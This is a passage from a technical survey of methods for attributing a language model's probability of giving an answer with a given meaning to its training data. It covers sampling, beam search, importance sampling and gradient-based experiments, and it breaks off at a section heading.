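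Sampling can estimate such a sum without bias, but it needs many draws when the sum is small. The chance that $N$ draws all miss a class with probability $P$ is $(1-P)^N$. Cooper and colleagues calculate that a 95% chance of at least one hit takes 299 draws when the class has probability 0.01. However, a single hit gives only a rough estimate of the probability. A relative standard error of $\eta$ requires at least $(1-P)/(\eta^2 P)$ draws, or about 100,000 for a probability of 0.001 and an error of 10%. The table applies both formulas and adds the number of draws that produce 100 hits on average, since the number of hits determines the noise in the gradient.

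| $P(C)$ | Draws for a 95% chance of a hit | Draws to estimate $P(C)$ within 10% | Average draws for 100 hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 900 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

For a common answer, a few hundred short completions take little compute compared with the gradients for the training documents. For a rare answer, most of the work is generating and judging completions that don't express it. Only the completions that do express it need a score vector.

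### Beam search, and why meaning is harder to search

Cooper and colleagues avoid most of this computation by using a form of beam search to find likely continuations instead of sampling at random. The search keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations, extends each with the 40 most likely next tokens, and again keeps the best 20. At the last step it keeps all 800 candidates and adds up the exact probabilities of those within five edits of the original. This sum is a lower bound on the near-verbatim probability, and computing it takes about as much work as drawing 20 samples. For a passage with a near-verbatim probability of about 0.01, the bound reached 89% of the value estimated from 10,000 samples.

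The search works because memorised text stays close to the model's most likely path. A 50-token continuation with a probability of at least 0.001 must have a geometric mean probability of at least about 0.87 per token, and it can differ from the model's top choice at no more than nine tokens. Such a continuation usually ranks high throughout the search. Its near matches mostly follow the same path, so the search finds many of them together.

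Edit distance also lets the program discard candidates early. If a partial continuation already differs from the original by so many edits that no ending could bring the total back to five, the program drops it and uses the space for another. A judge of meaning can't guarantee partway through a text that the candidate will fail. For example, "The author was not Alfred Russel Wallace" could continue with "but Charles Darwin" or "but Thomas Huxley", and the class it belongs to depends on that ending.

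The basic version of the search, which checks distances only at the end, could use an equivalence judge instead. For a short factual answer, it might find most of the class probability with little compute. For long answers, the probability is spread over too many phrasings. If the 800 most likely refusals each had a log-probability of −20, their probabilities would add up to less than 0.000002, even if the model refuses half of the time. The gradient of a beam-search total also has the truncation problem, because the search finds the most likely phrasings and misses the rest.

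### Using the probabilities of tokens the model did not draw

Ordinary sampling discards the probabilities of the tokens it does not draw. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, use them to make estimates less noisy. Their method needs a potential $\phi$, a function that gives a number for every unfinished text. For a class probability, a good potential guesses the chance that the finished text will belong to the class. For one completion, the estimate is

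$$\hat P = \phi(\text{empty text}) + \sum_t \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\text{text after the next token})\big] - \phi(\text{text so far})\Big)$$

where the potential of a finished text is the judge's verdict, 1 or 0. The program computes each expectation from the model's next-token probabilities and then averages the estimates over all draws.

Suppose a model always begins its answer with "It was", then writes "Darwin" with probability 0.8 or "Wallace" with probability 0.2. The potential is 0.7 at the start and after "It was", then becomes 1 if the name is Darwin and 0 if it is Wallace. After "It was", the expected next value is 0.8, which is 0.1 more than the current value. The expected change at every other step is zero, so the estimate is 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 whichever name the model draws. Ordinary sampling would give 1 or 0. An inaccurate potential leaves the average correct but may not reduce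 the noise. A potential that is exact at every step gives the exact probability from a single completion.

The gains vary widely with the quantity being estimated. Re and colleagues estimated how often GPT-2 produces particular phrases of one to six words. They could measure the gain reliably enough for 3,700 phrases, and for the median one, the new method needed 1.2% of the computation that ordinary sampling would need for the same precision. Rare phrases gained the most. None of the phrases of seven or more tokens appeared in four million ordinary samples, but the new method gave an estimate for each of them from 4,000 samples.

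These gains depend on knowing the phrase in advance, which lets the program calculate, at any point in a text, the probability that the phrase comes next. No such calculation exists for a meaning class, so a researcher would have to train a model to predict the judge's verdict. The closest test in the same study was estimating the probability that a generated story falls within a band of reading difficulty, which also depends on the whole text. Learned potentials reduced the variance of that estimate by a median of about 12%. The median reduction was 36% for estimating whether a detector would recognise watermarked text, because a simple formula could predict the outcome from the watermark signal in the text so far.

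Re and colleagues also applied the method to gradients. They followed a GPT-2 model through training and estimated the gradients of several losses, including measures of how far the model had moved from its starting point. Across 135 comparisons, the method's variance was between 11% and 98% of the variance of ordinary sampling. For one loss, it rose from 35% early in training to 92% at the end. None of the losses was a class probability, although the gradient formula has the same form when the outcome is a frozen judge's verdict. The 12% figure seems a more realistic guide to meaning classes than the results for phrases.

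### Importance sampling for rare meanings

Importance sampling deals with rare answers by drawing from another distribution $q$, called the proposal, that gives them more often. The proposal could be the same model with a hint in its prompt. To correct for the change, each draw gets the weight $w_i = p(y_i)/q(y_i)$, its probability under the original model and prompt divided by its probability under the proposal. The average of $w_i$ over all draws, counting misses as zero, is an unbiased estimate of $P(C)$. For the gradient of the logarithm, the researcher takes a weighted average over the hits:

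$$\nabla \log P(C) \approx \frac{\sum_{y_i \in C} w_i\, s(y_i)}{\sum_{y_i \in C} w_i}$$

The score vectors still come from the original model and prompt. This estimate has some bias because the weights appear in both sums, but the bias shrinks with more draws.

Suppose an answer has probability 0.001 under the model and 0.5 under the proposal, and both split that probability among phrasings in the same proportions. A thousand draws from the proposal then contain about 500 hits instead of about one, each with weight 0.002. Much of this gain disappears if the proportions differ greatly, for example if the model uses one phrasing 90% of the time and another 10%, while the proposal reverses these shares. The 500 hits are then worth about 62 equally weighted ones, because about 50 of them carry 90% of the weight.

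Re and colleagues show that the best proposal for estimating $P(C)$ is $p(y \mid C)$. It would estimate $P(C)$ without any error, but the gradient estimate would still be noisy because different phrasings have different score vectors. Researchers usually can't sample from this distribution directly, so they look for an approximation. This is harder for long texts because small differences in token probabilities multiply. If a proposal makes each of 60 tokens 5% less likely than the model does, the importance weight of the whole text is about 20.

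Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show that a good enough approximation can exist for language models. They estimated the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model generated one answer per request by always taking the most likely token, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. With 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Their proposal blended the original model with an altered copy that gives harmful answers more often, which kept the proposal close to the original. They matched the estimates from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 0.0001.

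Angell and colleagues estimated probabilities rather than gradients, and a gradient is more sensitive to which phrasings the proposal tends to produce. If the proposal rarely produces some common phrasing of an answer, a small sample may miss it. The weights of the sampled phrasings can then look even enough to suggest that the sample is adequate, but the attribution will still be wrong.

Zhao and colleagues ran into the same difficulty while training models to avoid undesirable outputs. As training makes those outputs rarer, the model's samples include fewer of them to learn from. In a small test with two-token outputs, where the probability of a bad output could be computed exactly, standard methods reduced it quickly at first and then made little progress. With a separately trained proposal that kept finding bad outputs, the probability continued to fall. The proposal's training objective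 rewarded covering many kinds of bad output rather than concentrating on a few, and attribution needs the same coverage. Unlike in their setting, the model doesn't change during attribution, so the proposal doesn't have to keep up with it.

### Temperature and top-k sampling

Samplers that exclude unlikely tokens change the class probability. Top-k sampling, for example, allows only the $k$ most likely tokens at each step. Dividing the logits by a temperature also changes the class probability, and a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. In the example with four completions, the three phrasings of the right answer have probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the wrong answer has 0.4. A temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, so the class probability falls from 0.60 to 0.47. Top-k sampling with $k = 2$ leaves only the wrong answer and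 the first phrasing, which gives a class probability of 0.43. In both cases the wrong answer becomes more likely than the right one, because the right answer's probability is split among several phrasings.

The gradient is wrong if the samples come from one distribution and the score vectors from another. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, which gives the phrasings weights of 9/14, 4/14 and 1/14 within the class. Averaging ordinary score vectors over these samples repeats the double-weighting mistake and gives document B an influence of 0.29, although it has none on the model's own class probability.

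A researcher who wants to explain the model's own distribution should sample at temperature 1 with no tokens excluded. To explain what a product's users see, the researcher should sample with the product's settings and use gradients of the log-probabilities under those settings as the score vectors. Importance weights can convert samples from one temperature to another, but they can't undo top-k sampling, because the phrasings it excludes never appear in the samples.

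The phrasings that top-$k$ sampling excludes can matter. With the largest Llama 2 model and $k = 40$, Cooper and colleagues found 1,289 *Gatsby* passages that the model could reproduce almost exactly but whose exact text had probability zero. Sometimes the reproduction differed from the original only by a space after a dash. The log-probability of the exact text is undefined under this sampler, so fixed-string attribution can't be used, but the class probability is still well defined. The 40 likeliest tokens can also change as the parameters change, which makes the class probability jump. A gradient computed with a fixed list of tokens does not predict that jump.

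Software built for fast text generation can assign slightly different token probabilities from the software that computes gradients, even with identical settings. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes this mismatch in reinforcement learning, where importance weights can correct it. Some methods weight each token by its own probability ratio, while others use the product of the ratios over the whole text, which estimates a different quantity. The class probability is a sum over whole texts, so it needs the product. A difference of 0.1% per token, always in the same direction, changes the weight of a 60-token answer by about 6% and that of a 2,000-token chain of reasoning by a factor of more than seven.

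## Experiments that attribute an outcome averaged over samples

No published study seems to attribute a language model's probability for a meaning class to the model's training data. Studies usually still attribute the probability of one text. For example, *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) looks for the training samples that most affect the likelihood of a given generated sentence. Several studies come close, though, because they attribute a quantity averaged over many samples, such as a robot's success rate.

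### Attributing a robot's success

The closest match in method is CUPID, which Agia and colleagues built for robots that learn by imitation. Training makes the robot's policy (the network that chooses its actions) give high probability to the actions people demonstrated. A low training loss doesn't guarantee that the robot can do the task, because success depends on many actions in a row. Agia and colleagues therefore attribute the policy's expected return $J$, the average of a return $R(\tau)$ that is 1 if attempt $\tau$ succeeds and −1 if it fails. For a language model, an attempt corresponds to a completion and an action to a token.

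They prove that the influence of a demonstration $\xi$ on the expected return is a return-weighted sum of influences on single actions:

$$I_J(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\frac{R(\tau)}{T} \sum_{(s',a') \in \tau}\; \sum_{(s,a) \in \xi} I\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\Big]$$

The term $I((s',a'),(s,a))$ is the influence of demonstrating action $a$ in situation $s$ on the log-probability of action $a'$ in situation $s'$. The division by $T$, the number of steps, comes from the training loss, which averages over the steps of a demonstration. The robot's surroundings also affect each attempt, but they don't depend on the policy's parameters, so they drop out of the gradient.

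The estimate follows directly from the formula:

1. Run the policy several times and record each return.
2. Compute the influence of every demonstrated action on every action the robot took.
3. For each demonstration, add up these influences within an attempt and multiply the sum by the attempt's return.
4. Average over the attempts and rank the demonstrations.

To get the influence on a class probability, replace the return with class membership. The influences on a completion's tokens add up to the influence on $\log p(y)$, so

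$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[\mathbf{1}\{y \in C\}\; I_{\log p(y)}(z)\big] = I_{P(C)}(z)$$

CUPID in effect already attributes the probability of a class, which here consists of all successful attempts. A check on whether the robot finished the task replaces the equivalence judge. If $P$ is the probability of success, the expected return is $J = P - (1-P) = 2P - 1$, so each demonstration's influence on the expected return is exactly twice its influence on $P$.

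In simulation, Agia and colleagues used three tasks with 300 demonstrations each, some of them clumsy. They used 100 attempts to score the demonstrations, removed the lowest-scoring ones or added the highest-scoring new ones, and retrained. The resulting policies consistently matched or beat those trained on data that another method chose, even though people rated that method's choices higher in quality. On a two-armed task, a version that also used a separate quality score beat a published policy with less than a third of the demonstrations. On one task, though, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse.

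The tests on a real robot arm used only 25 attempts to compute the scores and 25 to measure success. In one test, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf, using a different motion if another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, the motion correlated with the background colour, and the robot had learned to rely on the colour. Curating the data raised its successes from 11 of 25 attempts (44%) to 21 (84%).

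In another hardware experiment, a robot had to tuck a bin under a receptacle. The policy always slid the bin, which failed every time after the researchers changed how the bin's weight was distributed. Filtering and selecting demonstrations with CUPID raised success to between 84% and 88%, even though the scores came entirely from failures. This result is harder to explain with the formula, because the exact gradient is close to zero when an outcome is very rare, as success was here, and an estimate from 25 failures should be mostly noise. The improvement may be due to how the method approximates log-probabilities for this type of policy, which produces actions by gradually removing noise. Researchers whose samples never contain the target answer may not see a similar improvement.

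The rankings settled after 25 to 50 attempts on two of the simulated tasks and 50 to 100 on the third. Agia and colleagues point out that choosing data only requires ranking helpful demonstrations above harmful ones, which takes fewer attempts than estimating precise scores. These numbers are encouraging for common answers, but ranking a few hundred demonstrations is a much smaller problem than ranking millions of documents. Even at this scale, scoring the demonstrations took about as much compute as training the policy.

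### Choosing training examples by a model's average score

*NICE Data Selection for Instruction Tuning in LLMs with Non-differentiable Evaluation Metric* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to language models. It selects examples for instruction tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns to follow requests. NICE uses the score-function gradient to estimate how each example affects the evaluation score, such as the rate at which generated programs pass their tests, whereas earlier methods choose examples that lower the loss on reference answers. Models trained on the selected subset often did better than models trained on all the data.

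When the score is a pass rate, the set of programs that pass takes the place of the meaning class. Programs that pass the same tests can look very different, as can phrasings of the same answer, so this is close to class attribution with the tests determining which programs belong to the class. NICE can also use a reward model, which scores responses without a reference answer. The measurement is then an average score, as with a graded judge, rather than a probability. NICE's evaluation measures the quality of the newly trained model. A selection can be good overall even if the scores of individual examples poorly predict the effect of removing those examples.

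*Uncovering Scaling Laws for Large Language Models via Inverse Problems* (2025) calls for more research of this kind. It lists other common measures that have no usable gradient, including similarity in meaning to a correct answer and a judging model's verdicts, and suggests REINFORCE as a substitute. An equivalence judge would also belong on that list.

### Attribution within one round of reinforcement learning

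In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own training data, which complicates attribution because a sample that changes the model also changes what the model generates later. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by studying one round of proximal policy optimisation (PPO) at a time. In each round, the model first collects samples and then updates its parameters on them. The samples are fixed within the round, so it is possible to score how much each one contributed to the update.

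One of their measurement functions is the log-probability of a single action, which corresponds to fixed-string attribution. Another stands in for the expected return. Its version for language models is

$$f(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{ref}}}\big[A(y)\, \log p_\theta(y)\big]$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model at the start of the round, and the advantage $A(y)$ estimates how much better a completion was than expected. At that point $p_\theta$ equals $p_{\text{ref}}$, so the gradient of $f$ is the average of $A(y)\,s(y)$. If the advantage were class membership minus $P(C)$, this would be the gradient of $P(C)$ with a baseline subtracted. The equality fails once the parameters move, because the samples still come from the old model. Hu and colleagues' filtering method computes the gradient only at the start of the round, mainly to save computation.

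They score each sample by the dot product of its training gradient with the gradient of $f$, without an inverse Hessian. In a simple navigation game, the most harmful samples often had advantages with the wrong sign, so the model was learning to treat poor moves as good and good moves as poor. Removing harmful samples before each update let the models match ordinary training in 20% to 67% fewer rounds across several games and control tasks. Models trained with a similar number of samples removed at random did worse than those trained ordinarily. The researchers tried several removal rates and reported the best, which favours their method somewhat. Removing every sample with a negative score was often not the best choice, probably because the effects of samples don't simply add up.

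Hu and colleagues also trained a language model with 2.7 billion parameters to write less toxic text. They attributed the expected score from a reward model instead of the probability of a meaning class, and they ranked the model's own completions. Filtering discarded about half of the completions in each round and cut the total running time by roughly three quarters.

Measuring influence on fixed strings can also improve training, so better training doesn't prove that an averaged outcome is the right measurement. Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, discard completions whose gradients point away from those of a fixed set of answers that people preferred. In their main comparison of five models, exact-match accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 6 to 13 percentage points higher than with ordinary PPO. Neither study compares the two kinds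 of target in a way that would show which one better identifies the cause of a behaviour.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual meaning. A score describes one update, but removing the sample would also have changed every later round. The same problem affects attribution to pretraining documents if the model later went through reinforcement learning, since a document can change the completions the model then learned from.

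### Seeds, draws and misleading signals

Testing such scores requires a behaviour whose cause is known. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted such a behaviour in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and released the test as BehaviorTrace. The model first learned from ten supervised examples to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with the code word "QZXBT". Nautiyal then trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt, and gave a bonus to some early responses containing the code word. An attribution method should find these boosted responses. In a closely matched earlier set-up, leaving out the boosted responses and retraining lowered the rate of the code word by 15 to 35 percentage points, while leaving out the same number of random responses did not change it.

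The attribution methods found boosted responses at more than four times the rate expected by chance, but ranking by gradient size alone, with no target behaviour, did about as well. GRPO learns from a group of responses only if their rewards differ, and the bonuses created such differences, so the training steps with bonuses had large gradients. The methods had identified the steps at which the model learned something. They could not have found individual responses within a step, because the test stored only one combined gradient per step.

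Nautiyal therefore computed a separate gradient for each of a new set of responses, sampled from a saved copy of the model. By then 82% to 93% of responses contained the code word, and the model tended to give a low probability to those without it. A response's average log-probability predicted whether it contained the code word at least as well as any gradient method did. The table shows how much predictive power the gradient methods retained after a correction for log-probability. The last two rows give the AUROC for ranking a response with the code word above a response to the same prompt without it, where 0.5 is chance.

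| Measure | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of test prompts that produced the code word after training | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| AUROC, direction of the gradient | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| AUROC, size of the gradient only | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

The three training runs differed only in their random seed, yet they support different conclusions about which measure works. Drawing new responses from the seed-1 model lowered its direction score from 0.62 to 0.53, a score compatible with chance. A confidence interval computed from one set of responses would not have revealed this change.

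Class attribution varies with both the samples drawn and the training seed. Comparing two halves of the samples measures only the variation between draws, so measuring the effect of the seed requires training more than one model. Seeds also matter for image models. *Tracing Generated Samples to Training-Data Clusters in Flow-Matching Models* (2026) removed one cluster of training images at a time and retrained to find which cluster was most influential. Models with different seeds agreed on that cluster only 25% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. One attribution method picked the correct cluster for 29.5% of generated images when the reference came from a single seed, and for 48.4% when it was averaged over several. Checking a method against a single seed can therefore make it look less accurate than it is.

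One of Nautiyal's results supports sampling real completions. A target gradient computed where the model actually wrote the code word had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.30 across seeds with the code word's gradient in other responses. The similarity was between −0.11 and 0.00 when the target was made by putting the code word at the start of a reply, where it didn't naturally occur. A target made from a handwritten answer could have the same problem. The experiment used only one artificial word in one small model, and its targets were gradients of the word's log-probability in particular texts. BehaviorTrace doesn't test the gradient of how often the word appears.

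### Averages over the whole output

Some studies average over everything a model might produce and have no class at all. Quinzan, Munir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions*, want to know whether a batch of prompts contains some that lead a model to write insecure code. They treat the model's output as random. For each prompt they sample several completions, estimate how far the parameters would move if training gave each completion extra weight, and average the sizes of these movements:

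$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[\,\|H^{-1} s(y)\|\,\big]$$

A statistical test then compares the batch with a set of harmless prompts. The idea is that unusual code fits poorly with what the model learned, so the model would have to change more to accommodate it.

The program has to compute lengths before averaging, because the score vectors themselves average to zero when no class selects some completions and leaves out others. For example, if two equally likely completions have score vectors $v$ and $-v$, the average vector is zero but the average length is $\|v\|$. The program therefore has to apply the inverse Hessian to every completion separately, whereas class attribution needs it only once per prompt.

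On prompts about authentication, the test separated contaminated from clean batches almost perfectly once 40% to 50% of the prompts were malicious. On a more varied set about infrastructure, the AUROC peaked between 0.88 and 0.98, depending on the model. Quinzan and colleagues used models with three to seven billion parameters and a heavily simplified Hessian, estimated from 100 samples of code, which shows that gradients of sampled completions and an approximate inverse Hessian are practical to compute at that size. But their score has no direction and is never compared with a training document, so it can flag an unusual batch but not trace it to a source.

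Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models*, assign credit to the contributors of training data, who may each have supplied many images. The outcome they attribute is a property of all the images that a model generates, such as their quality, demographic diversity or visual appeal, rather than a meaning class.

These experiments use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages how much a contributor's data add to every possible combination of the other contributors' data. Suppose a language model gives an answer with probability 0.1 when trained with neither of two sources, 0.5 with either one, and 0.6 with both. Removing one source from the full set lowers the probability by only 0.1, because the other source contains the same fact. Each source adds 0.4 on its own and 0.1 when the other is already present, so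 its Shapley value is the average, 0.25, and the two values add up to the total increase of 0.5. An influence function, which approximates the effect of removing one item, would tend to undervalue both sources.

This approach doesn't need a gradient. A researcher could sample answers from each retrained model, have a frozen judge mark them, and use the share that fall in the class as the outcome. The obstacle is the compute required, because $n$ contributors form $2^n$ combinations and training one image model can take hundreds of days on a graphics processor. Lin and colleagues sample some combinations and briefly fine-tune a smaller, pruned copy of the model instead of retraining the full one. Their scores identified important contributors better than existing methods did in all three applications. The method suits questions about a few dozen publishers better than questions about millions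 of documents.

### Training on the probability of a meaning

*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO), a training method that runs the sampling and grouping steps at scale on language models. EMPO trains a model to reason without giving it any correct answers. For each question, the model generates several responses, and EMPO groups them by meaning. Each response's reward is the share of all responses that fall in its group. If five of seven responses agree, each of the five gets 5/7 and the other two get less.

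With many samples, the reward of a response $y$ approaches $P(C_y)$, the probability of the class that contains it. If the reward is held fixed while differentiating, the expected gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C_y)\, s(y)\big] = \sum_C P(C) \sum_{y \in C} p(y)\, s(y) = \sum_C P(C)\, \nabla P(C) = \frac{1}{2}\, \nabla \sum_C P(C)^2$$

This is half the gradient of the sum of squared class probabilities, and that sum is the chance that two independent responses mean the same thing. EMPO therefore trains the model to produce responses that share a meaning more often. The objective is related to semantic entropy but differs from it, because minimising the entropy exactly would require a reward of $\log P(C_y)$.

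EMPO's actual updates differ from this formula. Subtracting the group's average reward only shrinks the expected gradient, to about 61% of its size when the group has seven responses. EMPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, limits large updates, and skips questions whose semantic entropy is very high or very low. These steps change how much each class or question counts.

Zhang and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model on about 20,000 mathematics questions, using text-matching rules to group the final answers. Its average accuracy rose from 30.7% to 48.1%. For general questions, where such rules don't work, they used a small language model to group the answers, and another seven-billion-parameter model improved from 32.1% to 50.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They found that grouping added little computation. Their analysis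 suggests that EMPO mainly makes the model more likely to produce good lines of reasoning it could already produce, rather than teaching it new ones.

A small change would turn this into the gradient for one meaning: the program would give a reward of 1 to responses in the target class and 0 to the rest. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) show in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that most methods for this stage of training multiply score vectors by some coefficient, so existing software could compute this gradient. Many programs also divide each response's gradient by its number of tokens. That setting would have to be off, because it would give a two-token phrasing five times the weight of an equally likely ten-token one.

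EMPO is good evidence that sampled meaning classes can produce a usable gradient for thousands of questions, but it is weaker evidence about attribution. Training adds up many noisy updates, so errors in single gradients partly cancel, whereas an attribution may depend on one gradient estimated from a few dozen hits. Like semantic entropy, the quantity that EMPO increases doesn't depend on which meaning is most common. Zhang and colleagues also use the gradient only to update the model. They never multiply it by an inverse Hessian or compare it with the gradients of earlier training documents, so their results can't show whether the documents that such a comparison ranks highest are the ones the model learned its answer from.

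## Experiments on what the gradient of a fixed string picks up

If a string's gradient depended almost entirely on what the string means, there would be little reason to sample and judge completions. No published study seems to have directly measured how much phrasing contributes to the gradient in a real model. Several recent experiments come close by changing the form of a text while keeping its content, or the reverse, and comparing the gradients.

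### The same questions in different answer formats

Format and subject usually go together in test data. Tests of factual knowledge are mostly multiple choice, for example, so a gradient that tracked the format and one that tracked the knowledge would pick out the same training examples. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) separated format from subject by rewriting each of five English test sets in seven answer formats. The test sets cover trivia, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science and the output of computer code. In two formats the answer is a judgement such as "True" or "No", in four it is the label of one of four options, and in one it is written in JSON, a notation for structured data. Any two of the resulting 35 datasets can share a task, a class of format, both or neither.

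For 64 examples from each dataset, Kim and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss on the answer. They left out the parameters that belong to particular tokens, so two answers couldn't look similar just because they used the same letters. They then averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of examples from two datasets. Noise in the individual gradients pulls this average towards zero, so they corrected it:

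$$\tilde c(A,B) = \frac{\hat c(A,B)}{\sqrt{c_A\, c_B}}$$

Here $\hat c(A,B)$ is the average similarity between the datasets, and $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the average similarities between examples within each. If examples have an average similarity of 0.25 within each dataset and 0.10 across the two, the corrected value is 0.40.

Datasets with different tasks but the same class of format had a corrected similarity of about 0.4. Datasets with the same task but different classes of format had a similarity near zero, as Kim and colleagues also found for datasets with nothing in common. This ordering held across four families of models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and from early in pretraining to the end of post-training.

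This is strong evidence that a shared subject is not enough to align two gradients, but it is weaker evidence about individual facts. Nearly all the pairs in each average combine two different questions, so the experiment tests whether the gradients of different science questions are similar, not whether the gradients of two statements of the same fact are. An answer such as "B" also carries none of the content by itself. Kim and colleagues compared plain gradients, whereas an influence function applies the inverse Hessian, which shrinks directions that matter to many training documents. A common answer format could correspond to one of those directions.

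The same preference for format appears in training data selected with LESS, a method that picks instruction-tuning examples whose gradients resemble those of a target test. The LESS developers released the top 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples for each of three tests, and Kim and colleagues counted the answer formats.

| Target test | Answer format of the test | Share of the pool | Share of the selection relative to the pool |
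|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice knowledge questions | Letter | 0.9% | 3.7 times |
| BBH, difficult reasoning tasks | Step-by-step reasoning | 3.2% | 2.4 times |
| TyDiQA, questions in several languages | Short answer | 25.1% | 1.9 times |

The pool contained no data from the three tests. Letter answers were so rare in it that they still made up only about 3% of the selection for MMLU. The ratio for BBH depends on how the examples are labelled. Kim and colleagues used simple rules, which counted much of the pool's step-by-step reasoning as ordinary long text. When they relabelled it, the ratio fell from 2.4 to 1.7, but each test's own format remained the most over-represented.

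Kim and colleagues point out that training data in the matching format often raises test scores, so the skew isn't necessarily a fault in a selection method. Their results count against the belief that the selected examples teach the skills a test requires. They acknowledge that they used only question-answering tests, included JSON as the only structured format, and chose the three format classes themselves.

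### The same examples in different words

Smaller changes in wording or layout also affect which training examples are selected. In *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, Gu, Pang and Shen (2026) wrote five versions of the same target examples, with only incidental differences in wording or layout, and used LESS to select the top 5% of a training pool for each version. They measured the overlap between two selections as the number of examples in both divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 48% for a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 40% for a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, which means that two selections shared about 65% and 57% of their examples, respectively.

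On HellaSwag, where only the wording of the instruction changed, the overlaps were 23% and 18%, which means two selections shared only about a third of their examples. Random selections would share about 5%. The gradients therefore carried a good deal of information about content, but an irrelevant rewording still replaced most of the selected examples.

In class attribution, the class probability sums over phrasings of the completion but keeps the prompt fixed. So if rewording an instruction changes which training examples rank highest, summing over completions is unlikely to remove that sensitivity. A researcher who wants to explain a behaviour in general could also average over several phrasings of the prompt.

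Gu and colleagues reduced the sensitivity by computing gradients in a single layer. They chose a layer where the gradients were large but changed little between versions, and it was always near the middle of the network. This raised the average overlap to 56% for the Llama model and 47% for the Qwen model. Some of the gain follows from choosing the layer for its stability, but models trained on data selected this way also scored higher on average than models trained on data selected with LESS.

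### Invented facts and diluted evidence

The experiments so far compare gradients, but they don't establish which training examples taught the model an answer. Yu and colleagues built a benchmark, CATT, in which this is known. They fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, so the model could have learned each fact only from the documents stating it. In one task, a made-up function always returns the same made-up token. In the other, a rule assigns objects of one kind to one of two queues based on a single property, such as whether a vehicle has stalled.

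Between 1 and 50 documents state each fact. For the functions, a language model wrote every document separately, in genres such as a tutorial, a cheat sheet or an annotated test file. None of these documents use the form of the test question, which is "The output of", then the function and a number, then "is". One version of the task adds an equal number of lexical distractors, which copy the form of the question exactly and end in the same answer token but describe a different function.

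Yu and colleagues scored each attribution method by recall, the share of the $N$ documents stating a fact that the method places in its top $N$. On the function task, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with fifty. Recall for the method of Grosse and colleagues fell from 0.70 to 0.45, and the other gradient methods never exceeded 0.35. With distractors, TRAK found none of the right documents. An ordinary keyword search did well throughout, because each invented name is unique.

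Some of the decline may occur because an influence function estimates how much the model would change if one document had more weight. When fifty documents state a fact, that change is small for each of them. But it can still be larger than the change from an irrelevant document, so repetition alone doesn't explain why irrelevant documents ranked higher.

Yu and colleagues trace the problem to the gradients of the training documents. As with a meaning class, the gradient of a token's log-probability is $1-p$ times the gradient of its log-odds, where $p$ is the token's probability. After fine-tuning, the model often gives a high probability to the token that states the fact. The factor $1-p$ is 0.01 for a token with $p = 0.99$ and 0.8 for one with $p = 0.2$, so the ordinary loss weights the second token's log-odds gradient 80 times as heavily. Averaging over a document of more than a hundred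 words further dilutes the contribution of the token that states the fact.

One remedy tested uses log-odds for each token of the training document, and the other counts only the tokens with the highest scores. The table gives the recall for the simplest method, a dot product of gradients, on the function task with distractors and fifty documents per fact.

| Tokens counted | Ordinary loss | Log-odds |
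|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Ten highest-scoring tokens | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Across six methods and all versions of the benchmark, the two changes together raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. In one example from the queue task, a document that stated the relevant rule moved from 1,499th to 12th place out of 1,500. Its highest-scoring tokens were mostly names of objects with the ordinary loss and mostly names of queues with log-odds. Log-odds also improved the results of retraining on another benchmark, FTRACE-TREX.

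These remedies have drawbacks. Training minimises the ordinary loss, so a score based on log-odds no longer estimates the effect of giving a document slightly more weight. It may be better at finding the documents that taught a fact, but that is a different aim. The number of tokens to count is also hard to choose when nobody knows the right documents in advance.

CATT varies the wording of the training documents but not of the answers. Every answer is a single token, so its meaning class contains one string, and class attribution would be the same calculation as fixed-string attribution. The benchmark therefore can't test whether summing over phrasings helps. Its results show that attribution can fail because of the training gradients, which a new measurement function doesn't change.

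### Evidence that gradients go beyond wording

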